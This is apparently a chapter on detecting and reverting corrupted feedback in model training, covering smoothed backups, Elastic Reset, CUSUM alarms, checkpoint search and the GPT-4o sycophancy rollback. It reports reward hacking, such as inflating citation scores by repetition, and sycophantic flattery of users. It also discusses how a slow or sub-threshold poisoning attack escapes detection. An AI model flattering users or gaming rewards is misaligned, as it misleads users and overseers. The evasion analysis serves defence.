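The idea of averaging parameters over training goes back to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990 and is often called Polyak averaging. They studied optimisation with noisy gradients, where the steps keep overshooting the best point in random directions. The average of the positions visited is closer to the best point than the latest position. Classical Polyak averaging weights every position equally, while an exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent ones, which suits a model that is still improving. The original proofs assume a bowl-shaped objective with a single lowest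 point, so they don't cover neural networks.

### Cancelling noise and keeping an earlier model

A smoothed backup offers two benefits, and they work against different kinds of corruption. One is that it cancels noise. Each batch contains different examples and different labelling mistakes, so the parameters jitter from step to step. If the jitter were independent at each step, averaging would shrink its standard deviation by a factor of

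√( (1 − η) / (1 + η) ),

or to about 5% of its original size at η = 0.995. In practice, successive versions of a policy are very similar, so less of the noise cancels.

The other benefit is delay. The backup still contains part of an older policy, and reverting to it undoes some of the recent change.

The first benefit is mostly what helps with random labelling mistakes. A wrong label may push a parameter up at one step, and later labels push it down again, so the backup hardly moves. If biased or falsified feedback pushes the parameter up at every step, the changes don't cancel, and the backup follows the policy in the same direction after a delay.

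Averaging can also help when a policy cycles between strategies. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play games such as rock-paper-scissors and simplified poker against themselves. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent may shift from rock to paper to scissors and back as its opponent adapts, while the average stays closer to a balanced mix of the three. In most of the games, an opponent could exploit the averaged policy less than the latest one. The rewards came from the rules of the games and were always correct.

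### Evidence from mislabelled images

Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested averaging on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the training examples. They trained an image classifier as usual and kept a separate average of its parameters, which didn't affect the training. On correctly labelled test images from CIFAR-100N, the averaged model was 65.2% accurate, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10N the figures were 86.7% and 78.1%. The averaged model beat several methods designed for wrong labels, but the best such method reached 71.1% on CIFAR-100N and 92.7% on CIFAR-10N.

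The averaged model had learned fewer of the wrong labels. By the time it classified 90% of the correctly labelled training images correctly, it reproduced 28.8% of the wrong labels, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model at a comparable point.

On CIFAR-100N, this advantage didn't last. The average's accuracy peaked halfway through training and then fell to 55.5% by the end, no better than the ordinary model's. The learning rate shrank towards zero over the run, and the smaller steps let the ordinary model memorise every wrong label. Once its parameters had almost stopped moving, the average converged to them. When the researchers held the learning rate constant after the peak, the decline didn't occur.

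A team would therefore have to know when to stop. Morales-Brotons and colleagues chose the stopping point using images held back from training. The labels on those images were apparently correct, because the averaged model matched about 85% of them on CIFAR-10N, which would be hard if 40% were wrong. Developers who have only the corrupted feedback can't choose a stopping point this way.

The experiments also differ from fine-tuning in that they used a fixed set of image labels with unintentional errors. Morales-Brotons and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other tasks.

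### How corruption enters the backup

Suppose corrupted feedback moves a parameter by the same small amount at every step. Let L be the number of such steps by which the backup trails the policy. Each new step widens the gap by one, and the update then multiplies it by η, so

L ← η · (L + 1)

Starting from zero, the gap after d steps is η + η² + … + η^d, which equals η(1 − η^d) / (1 − η). The policy has moved d steps in all. Dividing the gap by d gives the share of the drift that the backup lacks, so the share it carries is

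1 − η(1 − η^d) / (d(1 − η))

| Decay rate η | Memory | Drift carried after 150 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 49% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 30% | 57% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 7% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.8% | 2% | 5% |

The backup never lags the policy by more than η / (1 − η) steps, which is 199 at η = 0.995. At this setting, the backup is useful if the team notices the corruption within about a hundred steps, but after several thousand it is almost as corrupted as the policy.

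A backup keeps absorbing drift after the corruption ends if the policy retains the changes and the software continues averaging. If an attack lasts 50 steps, a backup with η = 0.999 contains about 2.5% of the drift when the attack stops. After another 1,000 steps, the share rises to 64%. The share therefore depends on the time since the corruption began, even if the bad feedback stopped long ago.

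A longer memory keeps out more of the corruption but also more of the sound learning. In the hypothetical run, the feedback was sound through step 1,000, and the alarm came at step 1,400. If every step has the same size, and the good steps all point one way and the bad steps another, the available copies contain the following:

| Copy available at step 1,400 | Bad steps included, out of 400 | Good steps missing, out of 1,000 |
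|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 400 | 0 |
| Backup, η = 0.99 | 303 | 2 |
| Backup, η = 0.995 | 228 | 27 |
| Backup, η = 0.999 | 71 | 423 |
| Checkpoint from step 1,200 | 200 | 0 |
| Checkpoint from step 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint from step 600 | 0 | 400 |

The untouched checkpoint from step 1,000 is better than any of the backups, however late the alarm comes, but the developers don't know that it is the right one. They can use the backup at η = 0.999 without knowing which checkpoint is right, but it loses more good steps than the checkpoint from step 600 and still includes 71 bad ones.

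The rate of harmful outputs from a backup isn't proportional to the share of the drift it carries. In an earlier example, false rewards with β = 0.05 raised a harmful output from one in a million answers to 99.8% of them. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of this output changes in proportion to the parameters. A backup that carries 30% of the drift then produces the harmful output in about 4 of every 10,000 answers. At 57% of the drift, it produces it in 8% of answers, and at 80%, in 90%. A backup can therefore seem almost clean for a while and then become dangerous within a few hundred steps, so the team has to test its outputs before relying on it.

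### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, make reversion to an average a routine part of training instead of a response to an alarm. Their targets are reward hacking and language drift, in which a model loses fluency or other abilities as its proxy reward rises. The method, Elastic Reset, has five steps:

1. Copy the initial model to start the average.
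2. Train the policy with REINFORCE or PPO, and update the average after every step.
3. After a fixed number of steps, replace the policy with the average.
4. Replace the average with the initial model, so that the average doesn't slowly drift away over several rounds.
5. Keep the value function and continue from step 2.

The value function is PPO's baseline network, which estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. Its estimates are poor early in training, and Noukhovitch and colleagues believe the resulting noise makes the policy change more than necessary. After a reset, the policy learns again with better estimates. In a test of this idea, PPO drifted less for the same reward when the value function kept learning than when it was frozen.

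Updating the average takes negligible time, and the software can store it in ordinary computer memory instead of on the graphics processors that do the training.

The first experiment used two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. The researchers trained them together to translate French into German by way of English, but gave them only French and German sentences, so nothing in the feedback required the intermediate text to remain good English. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score measures success at the task, while a lower English score indicates more drift.

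| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Only the English-to-German model trained | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Both trained, no resets | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Both trained, KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Both trained, plus practice on French-English pairs | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Both trained, Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Averaged over five runs, Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the improvement in German without losing any English. Extra training on French-English pairs came fairly close, but it requires the original training data. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale with an older type of network. Training without resets lowered the English score from 32.6 to 30.0, while Elastic Reset kept it at 32.6 with a task score only 0.3 lower.

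In the second experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured drift by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as the model gives that text a lower probability. The reward rose from 0.489 to 0.596 with PPO and a KL penalty, and to 0.611 with Elastic Reset and a penalty a hundred times weaker. Perplexity rose from 32.45 to 33.45 with PPO and to 33.32 with Elastic Reset. The final differences between the two methods are smaller than the reported uncertainty. Elastic Reset's advantage was clearer over the course of training, when it drifted less at a given reward. Even without a KL penalty, it roughly matched the best results of PPO with one.

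In the third experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer technical questions from the website StackExchange. The reward model, trained on users' upvotes, picked the more popular of two answers 64% of the time. The researchers trained only small add-on matrices, so they needed to average only those.

| Measure | Before | PPO | Elastic Reset |
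|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Perplexity on StackExchange answers | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| Programming problems solved at the first attempt | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| Programming problems solved within ten attempts | 12.7% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

The programming problems are the most convincing measure because they were not part of the reward. PPO reduced the model's first-attempt success rate on them by almost a third, while Elastic Reset did not reduce it.

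Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that their reward measures are weaker evidence. They scored the sentiment models with the reward model used in training. They did the same for the StackExchange models, adding two other reward models trained on the same data. Without a gold reward model, they couldn't tell whether the true reward rose. The timing of the resets also helps the method when final scores are compared. In the translation experiment, the last reset came 4,000 steps before the end of a 50,000-step run, so the policy had little time to drift again.

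The resets did not correct the feedback. After each one, the policy resumed training on the same proxy reward, and if that reward favours bad outputs, the policy begins to learn them again. The method also keeps the value function, which would contain estimates learned from the corrupted rewards. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset interval based on when the model seemed to be overfitting, which is harder to judge when a team can't see the true reward.

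### What the resets restored

In the translation experiment, the English score jumped back sharply at the first reset, which is puzzling given the settings. The decay rate was 0.99, which gives the average a memory of 100 steps, but resets were 23,000 steps apart. By the first reset, the initial model's weight in the average should have been 0.99^23,000, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the average should have included 99.6% of any steady drift. Replacing the policy with this average should therefore have undone almost none of the drift.

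One explanation is that averaging cancelled noise. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe drift as a problem of noisy optimisation, and if random movement caused much of the damage, averaging the last hundred or so versions could have repaired it. The results of two variants are consistent with this explanation. Leaving out step 4, so that the average was never reset to the initial model, gave the same scores of 32.9 and 36.3. Resetting the policy all the way to its initial parameters gave only 32.5 and 33.3. If the benefit came from recovering the initial model, this full reset should have done at least as well.

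But noise would return as soon as training resumed, whereas the English score stayed above its earlier level after the reset. Morales-Brotons and colleagues saw no lasting benefit from copying an average back into training. When they did this after each pass through a set of correctly labelled images, the final accuracy dropped from 75.83% to 74.47%. They thought the average was only the best point in the region the model had already reached, and that further updates soon undid the improvement.

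The gain may have lasted because the French-to-English model trained with a better English-to-German model after the resets than at the start of the run. The English-to-German model supplied its reward and kept learning through the resets. That improvement can't explain the immediate jump, because the English score depends only on the French-to-English model.

The average may also have had a much longer memory than the paper's description implies. In a run on film reviews, Noukhovitch and colleagues kept an average with η = 0.995 without resetting to it. The policy had nearly reached the maximum reward before the average improved more than slightly. At that setting the average should have a memory of about 200 updates, so in a run of about 128,000 updates it should have followed the policy almost immediately. Step 4 also made a visible difference on this task, even though the resets were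 more than 20,000 updates apart and a 200-update average would have lost all trace of its starting point by then.

Less frequent updates would produce such a delay. If the software had updated the translation average every 100 steps, for example, the average would have had a memory of 10,000 steps. At the first reset, the initial model would still have had a weight of 10%, and the average would have reflected only about 61% of a steady drift. This is an inference from the results, but the paper states that the average is updated after every policy step.

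The experiments don't settle whether the average does more than cancel noise. If it doesn't, it gives little protection against feedback that consistently favours the wrong outputs. A team that uses Elastic Reset can check what its own average contains by finding which saved checkpoint it most resembles.

### The average as a moving anchor

A team can also use the average as the anchor for the KL penalty, without replacing the policy. Deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing networks, has long used a slowly moving copy of the network to provide stable training targets. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) applied a similar idea to preference training in a method called trust region DPO (TR-DPO). Its soft update moves the anchor slightly towards the policy at every step, using the EMA rule. Its hard update copies the policy into the anchor at fixed intervals,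 like the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says TR-DPO uses a moving anchor to address the same problem that led to reference resets, which is that the penalty grows until the policy stops improving. Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging reward models in WARM, and in the same year as WARM they used a moving average as the anchor in WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), an RLHF method.

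Zhang and Ba work out when such an anchor is stable. Consider one direction in parameter space. Let δ be the gap between the policy and the anchor, g the gradient of the reward, α the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. A further number, λ, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to a change in this direction. If g and λ change slowly, each training step turns the gap δ into

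(η − αβλ) · δ + α · g

The gap settles down only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. It is always below 1, because η is. Keeping it above −1 in every direction requires

αβλmax < 1 + η,

where λmax is the largest value of λ. At η = 0.99 the limit is 1.99. If αβλ is 1.5, the factor is −0.51, so the policy swings back and forth around the anchor but the swings die out. If αβλ is 2.5, the factor is −1.51 and the swings grow until training breaks down. For a fixed anchor, the same calculation gives a limit of 2, so moving the anchor slowly makes hardly any difference to stability.

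Stability in this sense means only that the policy stays close to the anchor, and the two can still move away from the original model together. Under a constant wrong gradient, the gap settles at αg / (1 − η + αβλ). From then on, the policy moves at a fraction

(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

of the speed it would have without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, that is half speed, so after 10,000 corrupted steps the policy has gone about as far as 5,000 unpenalised steps would have taken it. A fixed anchor with the same penalty would have stopped it at a distance of 100 such steps. The moving anchor slows the corruption down but never stops it.

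*Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) describes a method that penalises distance from both the previous policy and a periodically updated anchor. Because both references change during training, prolonged corrupted feedback could shift them too.

Zhang and Ba's experiments concern the benefits for ordinary training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with the help of a search engine and measured its average accuracy on seven sets of questions:

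| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with an EMA anchor | 34.8% |
| GRPO with an EMA anchor and a more precise KL penalty | up to 42.5% |

The anchor raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Most of the remaining gain came from calculating the KL divergence exactly for the most probable next tokens instead of estimating it from a single sampled token. On six sets of mathematics problems, the full method raised the average score of a 1.5B model from 50.3% to 52.8%. The best setting in the search experiments was η = 0.99 with an update every 10 steps, which gives an averaging window of about 1,000 steps.

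WARP did much worse than GRPO even though it also uses an average as its anchor. Zhang and Ba blame the form of its penalty, which counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token. In long answers, this makes the penalty a poor guide to which tokens to change. However, Zhang and Ba proposed the competing method, and WARP's designers intended WARP for alignment with human preferences, not for search.

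Zhang and Ba describe the rewards in these tasks as reliable, so their results don't show how well an EMA anchor works when feedback is corrupted. Maidment and colleagues' games illustrate why it might work badly. They also used the average as an anchor, and as the agent learned to avoid losing moves such as forfeiting, the anchor gradually stopped pulling it back towards those moves. This helps when the reward is right, but if the reward were wrong, the anchor would gradually stop pulling the policy back towards good behaviour.

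### Fast and slow attacks

None of these studies tests a smoothed backup against adversarial feedback. The image experiments involve accidental labelling errors, Elastic Reset deals with reward hacking and drift, and the work on moving anchors assumes the rewards are correct. Any claim that a smoothed backup protects against an attacker is therefore based on calculation.

The drift formula suggests that the attacker's pace would matter a great deal. Suppose the team keeps a backup with η = 0.999. If an attacker changes the policy over 100 steps and the team reacts at once, the backup contains only 5% of the change. If the attacker spreads the same change over 10,000 steps, the backup contains 90% of it by the end. Each step of the slower attack is also a hundred times smaller, which makes it harder to notice.

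A team can keep several backups with different decay rates, as Morales-Brotons and colleagues did with five in parallel. In the slow attack, a backup with η = 0.9999 would contain 37% of the change. But each backup needs as much storage as the trained parameters, and one that decays this slowly also lacks much of the sound training. An attacker who can alter the training software, as in Entezami and Naseh's experiments, might also tamper with the averages. A checkpoint saved before the attack, where the training software can't alter it, contains none of the change, whether the attack takes 100 steps or 10,000.

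## Deciding when to revert and what to restore

A clean checkpoint helps only if the team restores it in time, and the team usually has to decide before it knows whether anything is wrong. Any corrupted feedback keeps changing the policy while the team waits for more evidence, and may spread into datasets and other models. If the team reverts too readily, it discards what the model has correctly learned.

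### Weighing late alarms against false ones

A team can compare the two mistakes by putting a rough cost on each. If continuing to train on corrupted feedback costs nine times as much as an unnecessary reversion, and P is the probability that the feedback is corrupted, reverting is the better choice when

9 · P > 1 − P,

which means whenever P is above 10%. A team that follows this rule will often revert when nothing is wrong. Imagine 500 training runs, ten of which have corrupted feedback. If the alarm catches all ten but also goes off in 10% of the sound runs, there are 59 alarms and only 17% of them are real. The team should still act on each one.

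A false alarm does much less harm if, before reverting, the team saves the current policy and everything else it needs to resume training. If the feedback turns out to be sound, the team can resume from the saved policy and has lost only time. A second audit will often show whether the feedback is sound. By the formula for audit sizes given earlier, it takes about 33 labels to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 10%. These have to be new labels, because the old ones may have set off the alarm by chance.

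### The cumulative-sum test

An audit of fixed size suits a finished dataset, but during training the corruption can begin at any moment. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a method for this situation, the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which he intended for factory inspections. It adds up the evidence from each inspected item and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

In the hypothetical run whose feedback goes wrong after step 1,000, let trusted auditors check one of the judge's labels every two steps. They normally find errors in 10% of them, and after step 1,000 in 25%. Following each check, the software updates a running sum S:

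S ← max( 0, S + ln( probability of the result at 25% errors / probability of the result at 10% errors ) )

ln is the natural logarithm. A wrong label is 2.5 times as likely at the higher error rate, so it adds ln 2.5, or 0.92. A correct label is slightly less likely (0.75 against 0.90), so it subtracts 0.18. The alarm goes off when S reaches ln 1000, or 6.91, so eight wrong labels in a row would be enough to trigger it.

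When 10% of the labels are wrong, S falls by an average of 0.07 per label and keeps returning to zero. At 25%, it rises by an average of 0.25 · 0.92 − 0.75 · 0.18, or about 0.092, per label. Dividing 6.91 by 0.092 gives an average detection delay of about 75 audited labels, or 150 training steps, so the alarm would come at around step 1,150 instead of step 1,400.

The sum can't go below zero, so a long good record can't hide a new problem. Without this floor, the 500 labels checked by step 1,000 would have brought S down to about −36, and the auditors would have needed about 390 more labels just to bring it back to zero.

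With a threshold of ln A, false alarms are on average at least A audited labels apart. Here that means at least 1,000 labels, or 2,000 steps, and by the usual approximation the true average is well above 10,000 labels. A team can make false alarms much rarer by multiplying A by ten, which adds only about 25 labels to the detection delay.

The delay depends far more on how bad the corruption is:

| Error rate once the corruption begins | Average change in S per label | Labels until the alarm | Training steps |
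|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.02 | Alarm only by chance | No typical delay |
| 20% | +0.04 | About 185 | About 370 |
| 25% | +0.09 | About 75 | About 150 |
| 40% | +0.26 | About 27 | About 54 |

S tends to rise only when the error rate exceeds 16.6%, and an attacker who knew the settings could stay below that. The team can run a second sum designed for 15% errors, but at the same threshold it takes about 565 labels, or 1,130 steps, to raise the alarm.

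A sum that covers all subjects can also fail to detect a narrow attack. The earlier attack on labels about one company barely changes the overall error rate, so that sum would stay near zero. A separate sum for the company's labels, two-thirds of which are false, would reach the threshold after about 13 labels.

### What is still usable at step 1,150

The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the errors began, which is most likely just after S was last at zero. This estimate can easily be off by a few dozen labels in either direction. If it points to step 1,040, the checkpoint from step 1,000 looks safe, and in this case it is. A cautious team might still restore the step 900 checkpoint and repeat 100 sound steps.

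Among the smoothed backups, the one with η = 0.995 is still a reasonable choice at step 1,150. It contains 30% of the bad drift and lacks 93 of the 1,000 sound steps. The backup with η = 0.999 contains only 7% of the drift but lacks 544 sound steps. The backup with η = 0.99 contains about half the drift and would produce the harmful output from the earlier example in nearly 2% of answers.

### Scheduled and triggered resets

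A team that doesn't trust its alarm can revert at fixed intervals instead. The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps training on the unlabelled images it receives after release. Without correct labels, a typical method trains the classifier to be more confident in its existing predictions, so its mistakes become part of its training signal. Over a long run, these errors can build up until the classifier assigns almost every image to a few classes, which researchers call collapse.

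*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested methods that continually adapt a classifier, using runs of 7.5 million images in which one kind of distortion, such as blur, slowly gave way to another. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a classifier that never adapted. The paper also tested resetting the adapting classifier to its original parameters every 1,000 steps. Averaged over five tests, this simple method was 37.9% accurate, compared with 35.5% for the best earlier method and 20.5% without adaptation.

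A fixed schedule resets the classifier whether or not it needs it. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured accuracy just before and after each scheduled reset on the hardest images. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.32 points. On average, then, a reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The resets were still worthwhile, because average accuracy on these images was 9.77% with them and 0.32% without. But when a reset lowered accuracy, the classifier took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets.

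Lim and colleagues propose resetting only when the classifier shows signs of collapse:

- For each batch, the software measures how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. It triggers a reset when this concentration exceeds its own running average.
- It resets only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The further the concentration is above its average, the more layers it resets.
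- It keeps an average of past parameters and pulls the most important ones back towards it, so that the classifier doesn't lose everything it has learned.

The table shows the accuracy of ROID, an adaptation method that already mixes in some of the original parameters:

| Method | Easy images | Medium images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added resets | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| Scheduled full resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
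| Triggered partial resets | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

Both the timing and the extent of the resets affected accuracy. In a smaller comparison, average accuracy fell from 38.32% to 35.86% when the researchers replaced the trigger with a fixed interval of 20,000 steps, and to 35.39% when every reset covered all layers. They don't report whether another interval would have matched the trigger. When the distortions of the hard images changed at irregular times, scheduled resets did slightly worse than no resets.

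Late resets did lasting harm because corrupted parameters entered the stored average during the delay, and the average then pulled the classifier back towards them after the reset. Lim and colleagues deliberately delayed each reset until the concentration had exceeded its running average by a set margin. They cycled through four distortions 20 times, so past learning should have been useful. With ETA, another adaptation method, accuracy was 36.90% with prompt resets, 36.25% with a small delay, 28.29% with a longer one and 35.88% without resets. With ROID, the longer delay removed nearly all the benefit of resetting but did no net harm. An exponential moving average would make the contamination worse, so the researchers weight all parameter versions between two resets equally.

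The same reasoning suggests freezing a smoothed backup as soon as corruption is suspected, well before the alarm. In the running example, S reaches half its threshold about 75 steps after the corruption begins. If the software stops updating the η = 0.995 backup at that point, the backup contains about 13 bad steps when the alarm comes, instead of 45. If S returns to zero, the averaging can resume, so freezing the backup by mistake does little harm.

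In one test, Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that resets also occurred while the classifier was adapting correctly, and accuracy improved. They argue that a batch with very lopsided predictions is bad to learn from, whatever caused it. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning. The classifier changes only about 0.2% of its parameters and often recovers within a few dozen batches, whereas a language model may need days to repeat lost training. A fine-tuned policy also has no fixed set of classes whose balance would reveal a problem.

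Reverting on a schedule has one advantage against an attacker because it needs no detector. Restoring the original parameters every 1,000 steps limits any undetected corruption to 1,000 steps. But it also limits sound learning to 1,000 steps, so it suits a classifier that adapts quickly much better than a policy that has to improve over a long run. Elastic Reset avoids losing that learning by restoring an average of earlier parameters, but this removes the strict limit on corruption.

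### Choosing a checkpoint

Once the team has decided to revert, the training log is a poor guide to the right checkpoint, because the proxy reward may be highest for the most corrupted one. More elaborate rules based on logged rewards have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such rule, which judges a checkpoint by its rewards on the questions that the policy was least sure about. The method ranks the training questions from the last 100 steps before each checkpoint by how improbable the policy found its own answers, token by token, then averages the rewards for a small share of the most uncertain ones, such as 3%. The idea is that success on hard questions is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones. The log already contains the necessary numbers,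 so the method takes almost no extra computing.

The gains were uneven even with sound rewards. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on school mathematics, saved ten checkpoints per run and compared five rules for choosing among them on four tests. Their rule had the highest average score in 3 of the 12 model-test comparisons and tied for highest in 3 more. With Falcon3-1B, for example, it picked checkpoints that solved 20.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 17.5% for the last checkpoint, but the last checkpoint did better on university-level problems. If the rewards were corrupted, the rule would select the checkpoint that had best learned the corruption on hard questions.

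A team can instead test the checkpoints with judgements it trusts, and it doesn't have to test them all. With 14 checkpoints from steps 100 to 1,400, it can start in the middle:

1. The checkpoint from step 700 passes, so the corruption began later.
2. The one from step 1,100 fails, so the last good checkpoint lies between them.
3. The one from step 900 passes.
4. The one from step 1,000 also passes, and the team restores it.

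This works only if the checkpoint from step 1,100, with 100 bad steps, already fails the test. If the damage is still too small to measure, the search ends on a corrupted checkpoint, so it is safer to restore the checkpoint before the one the search finds.

### Retiring the faulty signal

Restoring a policy achieves little if training then resumes on the same faulty feedback. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide Chinese court cases, using a scheme that both reverts the policy and removes the faulty signal. Their main reward measures whether the decision is right. Six auxiliary rewards, which the software switches on one at a time, cover matters such as format, style and whether the cited statutes exist.

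The software periodically tests the policy on separate cases with known answers. If the best score has hardly improved over the last four tests, it permanently switches off the current auxiliary reward and returns to the checkpoint with the best score since that reward came into use. It restores the parameters, the optimiser's state, the learning-rate schedule and the step counter together. It does not restore the list of active rewards, because that would switch the retired reward back on.

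Hu and colleagues also examined what happens when a flawed auxiliary reward stays on. They rewarded the share of statute citations that were genuine, which a policy can raise by repeating genuine citations. An answer that cites two real statutes and one invented one scores 0.67. Ten more mentions of the real statutes raise the score to 0.92, even though the invented one remains.

| Model | Citation reward | Citations per answer | Score for applying the law |
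|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 3.18 | 0.667 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 12.46 | 0.669 |
| Citation reward retired, with reversion | 0.761 | 4.27 | 0.681 |

In the main experiment, with all six rewards, the full scheme reached an average score of 0.7786. The score was 0.7718 without reversion and 0.7684 with the main reward alone. These differences are small, and the extra tests and repeated steps require more computing. The scheme retires any auxiliary reward that no longer helps, whether or not it is faulty, but it never retires the main reward. If an error affected both the main reward and the test cases, the scheme would keep training on the faulty reward.

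### What else can carry the corruption

The policy is only one of the places where bad feedback leaves traces. The table lists the others and what a team can do about them:

| Item | How it carries the corruption | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser state | Averages of recent gradients keep pushing the policy the wrong way | Restore it from the same checkpoint or clear it |
| Anchor and smoothed backups | They may include steps from after the corruption began | Replace them with earlier copies |
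| Value function | It has learned to predict the corrupted reward | Restore it from the same checkpoint |
| Reward model | If it learned from false labels, it repeats the same false scores | Retrain it on labels the team trusts |
| Preference data | False labels mislead the next reward model or DPO run | Recheck or remove labels from the affected period |
| Saved outputs | They teach the bad habit as demonstrations, even without labels | Filter them or generate new ones |
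| Later models | They may have learned from affected outputs or started from an affected checkpoint | Test each one, then correct or retrain it |

The optimiser state is the easiest of these to deal with. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients. With its usual setting of 0.9, an average left over from the corrupted period pushes the restored policy about as far as nine more bad steps would, which is little compared with 150 and easy to avoid. Adam also keeps an average of squared gradients, which can distort step sizes for longer. Saving both averages makes a checkpoint about three times as large, so a team trying to save storage may not have them and would have to clear the current ones instead.

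Data are harder to deal with because a team often wants to keep them. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes training a robot to fold clothes for a competition. Several times, Larchenko went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on all the data collected since, including data from the newer versions. He found that this freed the policy from habits it was stuck in, though he made no controlled comparison. The simulator measured success directly, so he had reason to trust the data. After corrupted feedback, the same procedure would teach the restored policy the same errors again.

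### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a sound earlier version to return to in April 2025, when the GPT-4o update that added user ratings to the reward made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's later account explains why its checks didn't stop the release:

- Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.
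- Safety evaluations looked mostly at harm that malicious users might cause.
- In a trial with a small number of users, OpenAI tracked their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. They seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

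OpenAI had to choose between the trial results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in the reward. If users rate flattery highly, it raises scores in both training and the trial. The testers were a more independent source, but their doubts were vague and unquantified.

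The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the worst effects without changing any parameters. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

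Reverting the GPT‑4o update was fairly simple because OpenAI still had the previous version and knew how it behaved in use. But reverting didn't correct the feedback that had produced the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI also decided to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

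### The goblins

In a second case, the fault spread through several generations of models before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, while investigating complaints that the model was too familiar. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

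The habit grew much stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality ChatGPT then offered, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but it unintentionally favored creature metaphors because they evidently counted as playful.

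Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes how the habit could then reinforce itself, as the model mentioned creatures more often and some of its outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

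OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming assistant, OpenAI reports using an instruction that discourages such language. This suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model's parameters, and users can run Codex without the instruction.

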